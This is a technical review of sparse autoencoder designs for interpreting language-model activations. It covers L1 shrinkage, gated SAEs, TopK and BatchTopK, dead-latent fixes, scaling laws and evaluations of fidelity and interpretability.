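By 2026 many researchers had abandoned L1, still citing shrinkage as the reason. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), for example, used TopK SAEs specifically to avoid shrinkage. But Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found something L1 does well.

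In the middle layers of many language models, a few enormous activations put most of the variance along a single direction. An SAE has to reconstruct this direction and can do so in many ways. If a vector has a length of 10 along it, one latent pointing the same way can reproduce that length with a value of 10. Two latents on opposite sides of the direction, each 60 degrees from it, can also do so because their sideways parts cancel, but each needs a value of 10, for a total of 20. The L1 penalty is therefore lower for the single latent. TopK limits only the number of active latents, so it doesn't penalise the pair as long as there is room for both, and different training runs end up with different combinations.

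This had a large effect on the latents that matter most to the model's predictions. Delisle and Tan took the 50 latents in a GPT-2 TopK SAE whose removal did the most damage, and found that only about 6% had a close match in a TopK SAE trained from another random start. Adding an L1 penalty to the TopK loss raised this to 95%, while L0 and the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction changed by less than 1%. Across eight models, the share with a close match was between 95% and 100% for ordinary L1 SAEs and between 5.5% and 90% for TopK SAEs.

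The result supports the suspicion of Jermyn's group that pressure on strong activations is useful, although it concerns whether latents recur across runs, not how often they are active. Researchers don't necessarily have to accept shrinkage to get latents that recur, because Delisle and Tan got most of the same benefit with no L1 penalty. They removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 latents then had a match in another run.

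## Gated sparse autoencoders: separating detection from magnitude

In April 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to avoid shrinkage by changing the encoder instead of the penalty. They pointed out that an SAE's encoder both detects which latents should be active and estimates how strong they are. Only detection needs a sparsity penalty, which keeps far too many latents from being active. Penalizing the estimates just makes them too low. Their gated SAE separates detection from estimation and applies the L1 penalty only to detection.

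### The gate and the magnitude path

The encoder of a gated SAE has two parallel paths, each of which computes one number for every latent:

$$\pi = W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{gate}}, \qquad m = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{mag}}\big)$$

A latent's value is $m_i$ if $\pi_i$ is above zero, and zero otherwise. The gate determines only whether a latent is active, and the magnitude path sets its value. The decoder is the same as before.

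Two separate encoders would make the SAE about 50% larger. On the 512-dimensional residual stream of Pythia-70M, for example, each latent in an ordinary SAE has 1,025 parameters: 512 in its template, 512 in its decoder direction and one bias. A second template and bias would add 513. The DeepMind team avoided most of this by using the same template in both paths, apart from its length:

$$(W_{\text{mag}})_i = e^{r_i}\,(W_{\text{gate}})_i$$

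Here $(W)_i$ is the template for latent $i$, and the exponential keeps the scale factor positive. Each latent now needs only two extra parameters, $r_i$ and a second bias, bringing its total to 1,027. Because the two paths differ only in scale and offset, the encoder is equivalent to a single-path encoder with a thresholded ReLU, which later methods train directly.

In the five-latent example, lowering every bias by 0.9 removed the false positives but also reduced the correct values from 3.1 and 1.7 to 2.2 and 0.8. A gated SAE can lower the biases in the gate alone. With all the scale factors equal to 1, the result is:

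| Latent | Feature present? | Gate pre-activation | Gate open? | Magnitude | Latent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 2.2 | yes | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 2 | no | −0.7 | no | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | yes | 0.8 | yes | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 4 | no | −1.3 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | no | 0 | no | 0.9 | 0 |

With two active latents, the gated SAE has a squared error of zero, compared with 1.62 for the ordinary SAE. Real activation vectors are harder to reconstruct, because interference also affects the readings of the correct latents. The gate also can't distinguish a weak feature from noise. If the 0.9 on latent 5 had come from a real feature, the gated SAE would have removed it completely.

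### Training through a step function

The gate is a step function, so its gradient is zero, as with L0, and the reconstruction error can't teach the gate when to open. The team therefore trained the SAE on three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}(f)\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i \text{ReLU}(\pi_i) \;+\; \|x - \hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\text{ReLU}(\pi))\|^2$$

The first term is the error of the actual reconstruction, which trains the decoder and the magnitude path with no sparsity penalty on the values. The second is an L1 penalty on the positive gate pre-activations. These receive a gradient because the penalty is applied before the step function turns them into open or closed.

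The third, auxiliary term is the error of another reconstruction, which uses the positive gate pre-activations as latent values. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, asked on the AI Alignment Forum why this term was necessary, since nobody uses that reconstruction. Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, replied that without it the L1 penalty would be the gate's only training signal, and the easiest way to minimise that penalty is to keep every gate closed.

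The second and third terms together are almost exactly the loss of an ordinary L1 SAE. A gated SAE therefore learns its gate the way an ordinary SAE learns its whole encoder, but uses the gate only to determine which latents are active. Rajamanoharan defended this choice on practical grounds, noting that L1 training was already known to teach an encoder to detect features reasonably well, even though it shrinks their values. He thought there might be better auxiliary tasks.

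The auxiliary reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so its error can train the gate but not the decoder directions. In the example, the positive gate pre-activations are 2.2 and 0.8, the same shrunken values as before. A decoder trained on them would partly adapt to the shrinkage.

Running the decoder twice increases the computation in each training step by 50%. Total training time usually increases by much less, because much of it is spent producing the activation vectors or reading them from disk.

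### Tests on three models

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues compared gated and ordinary SAEs on three language models in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the NeurIPS 2024 version of the paper. They used the MLP neurons of GELU-1L, a one-layer model similar to the one Bricken's group studied. They also used the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs at five layers of Pythia-2.8B and four layers of Google's Gemma-7B. They trained each SAE on 1.2 to 1.6 billion activation vectors and varied the penalty to trace the Pareto frontiers.

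The ordinary SAEs had 50% more latents than the gated ones, usually 196,608 rather than 131,072, so that both kinds used the same compute in training. This gave the ordinary SAEs the advantage of a larger dictionary.

The gated SAEs nevertheless did better almost everywhere, and at many sites they needed only about half as many active latents for the same fidelity. The full results include these closely matched pairs:

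| Site | L0, gated | L0, ordinary | Rise in loss, gated | Rise in loss, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B layer 20, residual stream | 12.3 | 27.8 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-7B layer 20, MLP output | 24.4 | 56.8 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| Gemma-7B layer 20, attention output | 14.8 | 32.6 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Pythia-2.8B layer 4, residual stream | 16.2 | 28.1 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Pythia-2.8B layer 16, MLP output | 12.4 | 22.0 | 0.012 | 0.012 |

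The pair in the first row recovered about 97.1% of the loss. Zeroing the residual stream at that layer raises Gemma's loss from 2.5 to 19.6, so the remaining 3% is a rise of 0.49. A gated SAE with an L0 of 123 reduced the rise to 0.07.

Some of the larger gaps in Gemma are probably due more to failed training than to gating. At layer 6 of the residual stream, a gated SAE with an L0 of 4.3 recovered about as much of the loss as an ordinary one with an L0 of 25.4. But only 39% of the ordinary SAE's latents were alive, compared with 98% of the gated one's. The team had tuned the ordinary SAEs' learning rate carefully only on GELU-1L and found dead latents unpredictable. The layer 20 comparison in the first row is more trustworthy because 88% of the ordinary SAE's latents were alive.

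Gating did not outperform ordinary SAEs at one of Gemma's residual stream and MLP sites, however, according to an appendix. At the MLP output of layer 27, for instance, an ordinary SAE recovered 95% of the loss at an L0 of about 20, and a gated one recovered 94%. Scores for the attention outputs at the same layer were above 100% and therefore meaningless, because replacing those outputs with their average improved Gemma's predictions on the test text.

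Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly of Anthropic replicated the main result in June 2024. Gated SAEs had a much lower squared error than ordinary ones at the same L0, although Anthropic had put more effort into tuning the ordinary ones. TopK SAEs did about as well as gated SAEs, and later methods outperformed both.

Cunningham and Conerly used Anthropic's newer penalty, which multiplies each latent value by the length of its decoder direction. With the decoder frozen in the auxiliary term, as in the original recipe, the directions kept getting shorter and the scale factors $r_i$ kept growing. This is a version of the old L1 loophole. Shorter directions lower the penalty, larger magnitudes restore the main reconstruction, and the auxiliary term can't lengthen the directions because its copy is frozen. They solved the problem by unfreezing that copy. Rajamanoharan had described the same fix in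 the forum discussion, along with the alternative of freezing the decoder in the penalty as well.

### Checking for shrinkage

To check that the gated SAEs' values were no longer too small, the DeepMind team used the relative reconstruction bias $\gamma$, the single factor by which the reconstructions are too small. It has a simple closed form:

$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{x}\cdot x]}$$

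The first version of the paper defined $\gamma$ incorrectly, as the multiple of the original vector that comes closest to the reconstruction. This gives a different answer from the correct definition whenever the reconstruction's direction is even slightly wrong. For the earlier vector with perpendicular parts of length 3 and 4, an SAE that reproduces only the longer part gives a dot product $\hat{x}\cdot x$ of 16. The squared length of the reconstruction is also 16, and that of the original is 25. The correct definition gives 16/16 = 1, or no shrinkage, while the incorrect one gives 16/25 = 0.64. Under the incorrect definition, nearly every imperfect SAE would seem to shrink its values.

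Marks found the mistake soon after the paper came out. He also showed that the formula the team had derived was wrong even in one dimension, where a reconstruction of half the correct length gave 0.58 instead of 0.5. Rajamanoharan confirmed that he had rearranged the intended definition incorrectly, and the team corrected the equations and redrew the graphs. The conclusions stayed the same, because the error in the formula disappears as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

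With the corrected measure, ordinary SAEs on the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B had a $\gamma$ of 0.77 at an L0 of 10 and 0.88 at an L0 of 28. For gated SAEs, $\gamma$ stayed between 0.99 and 1.02 at every L0 from 8 to 123. A few runs of both kinds with very weak penalties failed badly, with $\gamma$ above 2, but gating removes shrinkage over the normal range of sparsity.

### Which parts of the method matter

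The team removed parts of the design one at a time, using only GELU-1L. Letting the auxiliary term train the decoder made the results worse, which supports keeping the effects of L1 away from the directions. Removing the scale factors $r_i$ made them slightly worse. Giving the two paths completely separate templates did not help and seemed to hurt a little, so sharing them does not reduce performance. The paper concludes that every key part was necessary for strong performance. That is a bit strong, since some of these differences were small and Anthropic's gated SAEs worked well with an unfrozen decoder.

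A more important experiment tested whether gating helps only because it removes shrinkage. The team took a trained ordinary SAE with the same number of latents, froze it and learned a new scale and offset for each latent's value. This "rescale and shift" control has the same form as a gated SAE, but it keeps the ordinary SAE's templates, decoder directions and choice of active latents. It eliminated shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap between the ordinary and gated SAEs.

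Rajamanoharan's group therefore argued that L1 also harms the directions an SAE learns. This is plausible because the penalty affects every parameter that can lower it. For example, it encourages the SAE to learn a combined latent for "the" in physics, and rescaling latent values after training can't undo this combination. In a gated SAE, the penalty doesn't directly affect the decoder, and the shared templates also learn from the unpenalised reconstruction error.

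One forum reader suggested a simpler design that drops the step function and computes each latent's value by multiplying its gate value by a learned factor. The team replied that L1 had "tainted" the gate values, so the SAE should use as little information from them as possible. With the step function, it uses only one bit per latent.

The control doesn't prove that better directions account for the rest of the gap, though, because it keeps the ordinary SAE's choices about when each latent is active, including any poor ones. When the team replaced both encoders with a slower search algorithm, the gated dictionaries had only a small advantage, so much of the improvement seems to come from the encoder.

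Some of the advantage may come from removing weak activations that contribute little. Ordinary SAEs have many of these, and each one adds as much to L0 as a strong activation does. The DeepMind team acknowledged that setting them to zero after training, as Riggs and Brinkmann had done in Pythia-70M, might be an easy way to close part of the gap. The team did not include this control, so it's unclear how much of the advantage would remain.

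### Human ratings of 342 latents

Better reconstruction would be of little use if the latents made less sense, as had happened with Anthropic's tanh penalty. The DeepMind team therefore had five people rate 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B and seven rate 192 from Gemma-7B, with half the latents coming from each kind of SAE. The raters looked for an explanation of each latent's behaviour, especially on its strongest examples, and marked it as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable, without knowing which kind of SAE it came from.

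The team scored these answers as 2, 1 and 0 and compared pairs of latents that had the same model, layer, site and rater. The gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. A one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.060, meaning that if the two kinds were equally interpretable, a result favouring gated latents at least this strongly would occur about 6% of the time. This evidence is too weak to show that gated latents are more interpretable, but they are unlikely to be much less interpretable, which was the main concern.

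The advantage was concentrated in MLP outputs, where the gated latents scored 0.40 higher (p = 0.003). The difference was 0.05 for attention outputs and −0.07 for the residual stream. Each site had only 57 pairs, and the results were also broken down by layer and rater, so the MLP result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

The raters were all authors or their colleagues. They saw a histogram of each latent's activations and examples from the whole range, so the blinding may have been imperfect. In Anthropic's own blind test, Cunningham and Conerly hid the weakest activations, which looked noticeably different in gated and TopK SAEs and would have revealed the method. They scored 100 latents for consistency and complexity and found no discernible difference between the methods. Together, the two studies are decent evidence that gating doesn't make strong activations harder to understand.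 Neither tested whether the latents are more useful for explaining or changing what a model does.

### Whether a more expressive encoder overfits

A more powerful encoder could find patterns that the language model itself can't use. Bricken's group had avoided stronger search methods because of this risk. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah had likewise leaned towards SAEs because they seemed more likely to find only true features, although SAEs were also harder to train reliably. A gated SAE weakens that argument because its step function has no counterpart in a transformer's MLP and attention layers.

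Rajamanoharan and colleagues replied that they saw no evidence of such overfitting, because they had measured fidelity on text not used in training and had people check the latents. The test on new text rules out memorisation of the training data, but a pattern can recur in new text without the language model using it. The team conceded that their tests did not show whether the latents were meaningful steps in the model's computation. The ablations are somewhat more reassuring, because the gate adds only two parameters per latent and the much more flexible version with separate templates reconstructed no better. Extra flexibility alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gains.

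The step function causes a problem for integrated gradients, a method that estimates the effect of a change by adding up gradients as the change is made gradually. Suppose an earlier part of the model raises the reading for latent 1 in the example from 0 to 3.1. The latent stays at zero until the reading passes 0.9, jumps to 0.9 and then rises smoothly to 3.1. The gradients add up to only 2.2, because the jump has no gradient. Marks thought that sampling enough points close to the jump would keep the error small, but one of the paper's authors replied that a method using only derivatives can't detect the jump. Researchers who trace connections between gated latents can avoid the problem by making the change and measuring its effect directly, which takes more computation.

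## TopK and BatchTopK: fixing the number of active latents

Gated SAEs still need an L1 penalty to train the gate, and anyone who wants a particular L0 has to try several penalty coefficients to get it. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty. The user picks a whole number $k$, and on every token the SAE keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero:

$$f = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

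Training minimises only the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$. L0 equals $k$ by construction, and the loss has no term that shrinks the activations.

With $k = 2$, the SAE in the five-latent example keeps 3.1 and 1.7 at full size and has a squared error of zero, as the gated SAE did. This result depends on choosing the right $k$. With $k = 1$, the SAE drops the 1.7 and has an error of 2.89. With $k = 3$, it also keeps the false 0.9 on latent 5 and has an error of 0.81.

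### The k-sparse autoencoder

The TopK rule is about a decade older than its use on language models. In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2013) applied it to small images of handwritten digits and toys. They wanted features useful for classifying the images, and an encoder much faster than classical sparse coding. Their encoder and decoder shared one matrix, and picking the $k$ largest units was the network's only nonlinearity.

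They also worked out a condition under which one pass through the encoder finds the right units without any search. Let $\mu$ be the largest overlap between any two directions in the dictionary, measured as the absolute cosine similarity. If an input is a sum of $k$ directions with strengths from $z_1$ (the largest) down to $z_k$ (the smallest), the $k$ largest readings belong to the correct directions whenever

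$$k\mu \le \frac{z_k}{2z_1}$$

This holds because interference can lower a correct reading or raise an incorrect one by at most $k\mu z_1$. For two features with strengths of 3.1 and 1.7, overlaps of up to 0.137 are safe. For 64 equally strong features, the limit is 1/128, or about 0.008. No dictionary with four times as many directions as GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions can keep every overlap that low. The condition describes the worst case, so TopK may still choose well on a language model, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

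Makhzani and Frey ran into dead units too. Only active units learn from the error, so with $k = 15$ on the digits, training soon matched certain units to groups of similar images and kept reinforcing them, while other units never received an update. They avoided this by starting with $k = 100$ and lowering it steadily to 15 over the first half of training.

### The comparison with ReLU, gated and ProLU SAEs

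In June 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used TopK on GPT-2 small and on a series of models with GPT-4's architecture, including GPT-4 itself. They took activation vectors from the residual stream three quarters of the way through GPT-2 and five sixths of the way through the others. They scaled every vector to length one, which kept a few very long vectors from dominating the error.

With 32,768 latents on GPT-2, TopK SAEs had a lower squared error than ReLU SAEs at the same L0 and about the same error as gated SAEs. They also did better than SAEs with ProLU, an activation function by Glen Taggart that zeroes every pre-activation below a learned threshold. The advantage over ReLU grew as the dictionaries got larger.

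TopK did even better when the team spliced the reconstructions into the language model. With 131,072 latents, it damaged the model's predictions less than any of the alternatives at a given L0. It did less damage even when the SAEs had the same squared error, so the TopK reconstructions must have been more accurate in directions that affect those predictions, though the paper doesn't explain why.

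OpenAI was testing its own method, but it tuned the learning rates and penalties of the alternatives and trained them for several passes through 6.4 billion tokens. Anthropic's replication also found that TopK and gated SAEs performed about equally well. TopK's advantage over plain ReLU therefore looks reliable. Its clearest benefit over gating is convenience, because a researcher can set L0 exactly without searching for a penalty coefficient.

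To check for shrinkage, the OpenAI team froze each SAE's decoder and its choice of active latents, then searched for the latent values that minimised the reconstruction error. In ReLU SAEs, the best values were larger on average than the encoder's, as expected with an L1 penalty. In TopK SAEs, the best values were equally likely to be higher or lower than the encoder's, and the corrections were smaller. Correcting the values closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK, so ReLU SAEs must also have worse directions or a worse choice of latents. DeepMind had reached the same conclusion with its "rescale and shift" control.

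Training a ReLU SAE with a weak penalty and applying TopK or a threshold afterwards sometimes worked better than training it with a strong penalty. Some of the newer methods' advantage can therefore come from cutting off weak activations, without any change to training. This finding is relevant to a control that DeepMind left out.

### Reviving dead latents

A TopK latent that never makes the top $k$ receives no gradient, and this problem is worse in large dictionaries. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents died in some of OpenAI's SAEs. Two changes prevented most of these deaths. The first was to initialize each latent's encoder template parallel to its decoder direction, although training could then move them apart.

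The second was an auxiliary loss called AuxK, which gives dead latents something to learn. It counts a latent as dead after about 10 million tokens without an activation. On each token, the SAE first makes its normal reconstruction, which leaves an error $e = x - \hat{x}$. It then takes the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and uses their values to build a reconstruction $\hat{e}$ of that error. The full loss is

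$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\|e - \hat{e}\|^2$$

The dead latents thus learn to represent what the live ones miss, until some have large enough pre-activations to enter the top $k$. Since the SAE has already computed all the pre-activations, AuxK increases training compute by only about 10%.

### Scaling laws

Setting L0 exactly made it practical to measure how the error depends on dictionary size and sparsity. For SAEs trained on GPT-4 until the loss stopped improving, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) followed this formula, with $M$ latents in the dictionary:

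$$\begin{aligned} L(M,k) = {} & \exp(-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln M - 0.042\ln k\,\ln M) \\ & + \exp(-1.32 - 0.085\ln k) \end{aligned}$$

The first term falls as the dictionary grows. The second depends only on $k$, and the team calls it the irreducible loss. Putting numbers into the formula gives:

| Latents in the dictionary | FVU at $k = 32$ | FVU at $k = 128$ |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
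| 1,048,576 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Irreducible term alone | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Doubling the dictionary lowers the first term by 11% at $k = 32$ and by 14% at $k = 128$, so a larger dictionary helps more when more latents can be active. The formula stops working as $k$ approaches the dimension of the activation vectors.

Gao's team had not expected an irreducible term, because a large enough dictionary could contain a direction for every possible vector. The term therefore can't be a lower limit on the reconstruction error at every dictionary size. It describes the trend over the sizes they trained, and the formula fitted much worse without it.

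The team's best guess is that activation vectors contain a mixture of more and less structured parts. To test SAEs on data with no structure, they trained some on random Gaussian vectors with 768 dimensions. Doubling the dictionary size lowered the error by about 3% on these vectors, compared with about 16% on GPT-2's activations. If the error on part of the activations fell this slowly, it would look almost constant over any practical range of dictionary sizes. The team acknowledges that it doesn't fully understand the term.

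Larger dictionaries also need more data. The number of tokens before the loss settled grew roughly as $M^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 and $M^{0.65}$ for GPT-4, so each doubling of the dictionary required 50 to 60% more tokens. This pattern can't continue forever, because each latent would eventually have almost no examples to learn from. The activations of larger language models were also harder to reconstruct. At $k = 32$, reaching the same FVU took a larger dictionary, and adding latents reduced the error more slowly.

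### Sixteen million latents on GPT-4

The team's largest SAE had 16 million latents and trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. Only 7% of its latents were dead at the end of training, compared with 65% in Anthropic's 34-million-latent SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet. The team lacked the compute to train it until the loss leveled off, so a longer run would have given a somewhat better reconstruction.

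When this SAE's reconstructions replaced the activations at a single layer, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% as much compute.

### Probes, explanations and ablations

Gao and colleagues wanted useful latents as well as accurate reconstructions, so they also tried to measure usefulness. They collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising a text's sentiment or language, and checked how well the best single latent did on each. TopK latents generally did better than ReLU latents, and both did much better than individual dimensions of the residual stream. This test is limited because the researchers had to decide in advance which features a model ought to have.

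The researchers worried that explanations of latents could be too broad. For example, one latent was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation covering every "stop" scored well under OpenAI's earlier method. They switched to Neuron to Graph (N2G), a program that uses little compute and describes a latent as a set of short token patterns. N2G shortens each example to the smallest ending that still activates the latent, then tests which of the remaining tokens can be replaced by any token.

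At a similar L0, the N2G patterns for TopK latents matched more than 1.5 times as many of the actual activations as those for ReLU latents, with a precision at most 10% lower. The team took this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious activations. But N2G can express only very simple patterns, so the test is weak evidence about latents for abstract concepts.

They also removed latents one at a time and examined how the scores for possible next tokens changed, at that position and the positions after it. If $v$ is the list of all these changes, then

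$$\frac{\big(\sum_i |v_i|\big)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}$$

is roughly the number of scores that the removal affected. If it changes ten scores equally and leaves the rest alone, the result is 10. For latents in GPT-2, the effective number was 10 to 14% of all the scores. For individual dimensions of the residual stream it was 60%, about what a random vector would give.

Larger dictionaries generally improved all these measures, but the best $k$ depended on the measure. Raising $k$ made latents harder to explain with token patterns, but it also concentrated their effects and improved the classification scores. At $k = 512$ in GPT-2, which has only 768 dimensions, those gains reversed and many latents were active very often. A lower squared error was therefore little help in choosing $k$. The team also acknowledged that many randomly sampled activations, especially in GPT-4, did not fit a single meaning.

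### Multi-TopK

Training one SAE and choosing its sparsity later would be convenient, but an ordinary TopK SAE overfits to the $k$ used in training. Using a few more latents than $k$ still reduces the error slightly, but using many more makes it much worse. The extra latents were always zeroed in training, so nothing ensured that their values would be useful. In the five-latent example, a third latent likewise adds only interference.

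Multi-TopK trains the SAE with two budgets at once, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(k) + \tfrac{1}{8}\,\mathcal{L}(4k)$$

With $k = 32$, for example, the SAE makes one reconstruction from the top 32 latents and another from the top 128, and the second error counts for an eighth as much in the training loss. This was enough for the error to keep falling as the team activated more latents after training. The SAE did slightly worse at the original $k$, a reasonable tradeoff for a user who needs several levels of sparsity.

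SAEs trained with Multi-TopK could also switch from a fixed number of active latents to a fixed threshold after training without any loss in reconstruction. Ordinary TopK SAEs could do so only if the threshold left fewer latents active than in training.

### One budget for every token

One reason to replace the fixed number is that some tokens are probably harder to describe than others. In GPT-2, tokens late in a passage were harder to reconstruct than early ones, perhaps because the model had gathered more information by then. TopK uses the same number of latents for every token, so it includes unnecessary latents for simple tokens and leaves out useful ones for complex tokens.

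A fixed $k$ probably also distorts latents that ought to be active very often. The two latents active most often in the GPT-2 SAEs tracked position in the passage and fired on roughly 40% and 35% of tokens. Gao's team suspected that both would have fired more often if stronger latents hadn't pushed their weak values out of the top $k$. They thought it would be better to constrain the average L0 and let the number of active latents vary from token to token.

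### BatchTopK

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the TopK limit to a whole batch instead of to each token. For a batch of $B$ tokens, the SAE ranks all the pre-activations together and keeps the largest $B \times k$. The average is still $k$ active latents per token, but a single token can have more or fewer.

Suppose the five-latent example has a second token with pre-activations of 2.2, 1.9, 2.5, 0.1 and 0.3, and that the three large values come from real features. With an average budget of two, the batch keeps four values:

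| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Latent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token, pre-activations | 3.1 | 0.2 | 1.7 | −0.4 | 0.9 |
| Second token, pre-activations | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| First token after TopK | 3.1 | 0 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Second token after TopK | 2.2 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| First token after BatchTopK | 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second token after BatchTopK | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

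TopK drops the second token's 1.9, for a total squared error of 3.61. BatchTopK keeps the 1.9 but drops the first token's 1.7, for a total of 2.89. The total error is lower, but the first token is reconstructed less accurately than under TopK, because the two tokens have five real features between them and the budget allows only four active latents. An average budget of 2.5 latents per token would have kept all five.

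*Priors in Time* (2025) expresses the difference through Lagrange multipliers, which here measure how much one more active latent would reduce the error. TopK constrains each token separately, so each token has its own multiplier. In the example, the first token's last active latent reduces the error by 2.89, while another active latent for the second token would reduce it by 3.61. BatchTopK has one multiplier for the whole batch, so it activates the latent that reduces the error more.

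A batch-wide ranking is awkward to use after training because a token's latents would depend on the other tokens in its batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to a fixed threshold, which they set by averaging the smallest value kept in each of many batches. In the batch above, the smallest is 1.9. If the average over all batches were 1.8, the SAE would keep every pre-activation above 1.8 and zero the rest, which happens to give these two tokens the same latents as before. With a fixed threshold, the average L0 on new text is only approximately $k$.

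### How well BatchTopK reconstructs

The three researchers trained both kinds of autoencoder on the residual streams of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, using a billion tokens and an average of 16, 32 or 64 active latents. At each of these levels on both models, BatchTopK had a lower squared error than TopK and did less damage to the model's predictions. This advantage largely held for GPT-2 dictionaries of 3,072 to 24,576 latents.

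The number of active latents in these SAEs varied widely, from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others. Many of the tokens with very few active latents were the special token that marks the start of a text, which carries no information about what follows. TopK would have used as many latents on that token as on any other.

BatchTopK's advantage over JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent, was less consistent. On GPT-2, BatchTopK did better on both measures. On Gemma, it had a lower squared error at every sparsity level, but it did less damage to predictions only at the sparsest setting, 16 latents. Bussmann's team trained JumpReLU at just three penalty strengths per model, so the evidence about which method is better is fairly weak. They did not test interpretability, and assumed that BatchTopK latents would be about as easy to understand as TopK ones because the methods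 are so similar.

Delisle and Tan later found that BatchTopK modestly improves the reproducibility of latents in models with a dominant direction. Of the 50 latents that mattered most to Qwen-2.5-7B's predictions, 33% had a close match in another BatchTopK run, compared with 6% for TopK. For GPT-2, BatchTopK raised the share to only 17.5%. Ordinary L1 SAEs are far more reproducible, so letting the number of active latents vary between inputs does little to solve the problem.

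### Other ways to share out the budget

Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, independently proposed nearly the same rule as BatchTopK under the name Mutual Choice. The paper treats the problem as matching tokens with latents under a limited number of matches. Both methods assume that the largest pre-activations contribute most to the reconstruction, as the paper states. This can fail when two latents with similar directions both have large pre-activations because of one feature, since the second latent then adds little.

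Ayonrinde's other rule, Feature Choice, limits the matches per latent instead of per token. Each latent is active on the tokens where its pre-activation is highest, and latents that are usually active more often get larger quotas. Every latent is active in every batch, so none can die. In GPT-2, SAEs fine-tuned with this rule recovered more of the loss than TopK SAEs at the same sparsity. The quota seems risky for rare features, though, because a latent whose feature is absent from a batch of 1,536 tokens still has to be active on something else.

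In *AdaptiveK*, Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) tried to predict how many latents each input needs. They had GPT-4.1-mini rate the complexity of passages from 0 to 10, then trained a linear probe to predict the rating from the language model's activations. The predicted rating sets $k$, which in one example from Pythia-160M ranged from 103 for simple text to 394 for complex text. They report better reconstruction than fixed-sparsity methods across ten language models. But the ratings describe whole passages of 1,024 tokens, while the number of latents needed may change from one token to the next. Also, the activations for a passage that is difficult to read aren't necessarily difficult to reconstruct.

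*SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) adds a small network that predicts $k$ for each input. A smooth approximation of TopK makes it possible to train this network on the reconstruction error. On Gemma 2 2B, SoftSAE explained slightly more variance than Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries. On image embeddings, it was about level with TopK and BatchTopK, with TopK marginally ahead. Training on Gemma took about 6 hours instead of 2.5. These results suggest that predicting $k$ for each input is not a large improvement over BatchTopK's simple ranking.

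Top-AFA activates latents until the length of the latent vector matches a target computed from the length of the input. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) reports that Top-AFA has a lower squared error than TopK and BatchTopK at two of the three GPT-2 layers tested. Using more latents still usually reduces the error, so choosing their number automatically doesn't remove the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, contrary to the paper's claim.

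### Fidelity in the larger releases

TopK is still in wide use. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, provides TopK SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models, with $k$ set to 50 or 100 and up to 128,000 latents per dictionary. The team kept OpenAI's auxiliary loss, with the same weight of 1/32, and almost all the SAEs finished training with a negligible number of dead latents. The team also discarded activation vectors with extremely large norms, which would have destabilised training.

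Such vectors can make a TopK SAE look far better than it is. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for the older Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but about 99.9% of the variance lay along one direction. The SAEs reproduced that direction almost exactly and left 33% of the variance in all the other directions unexplained. Dropping the first token of each text hardly helped, because the dominant direction still accounted for 99.7% of the variance.

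Loss recovered can be just as insensitive. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes BatchTopK SAEs for Qwen3-8B with about 64,000 latents and an L0 of about 86. An SAE trained on 5 million randomly selected tokens recovered 98.4% of the loss, and one trained on 500 million, a hundred times as many, recovered 98.9%. SAEs may need surprisingly little data to preserve the model's predictions, but scores this close to the maximum also leave little room to measure improvement.

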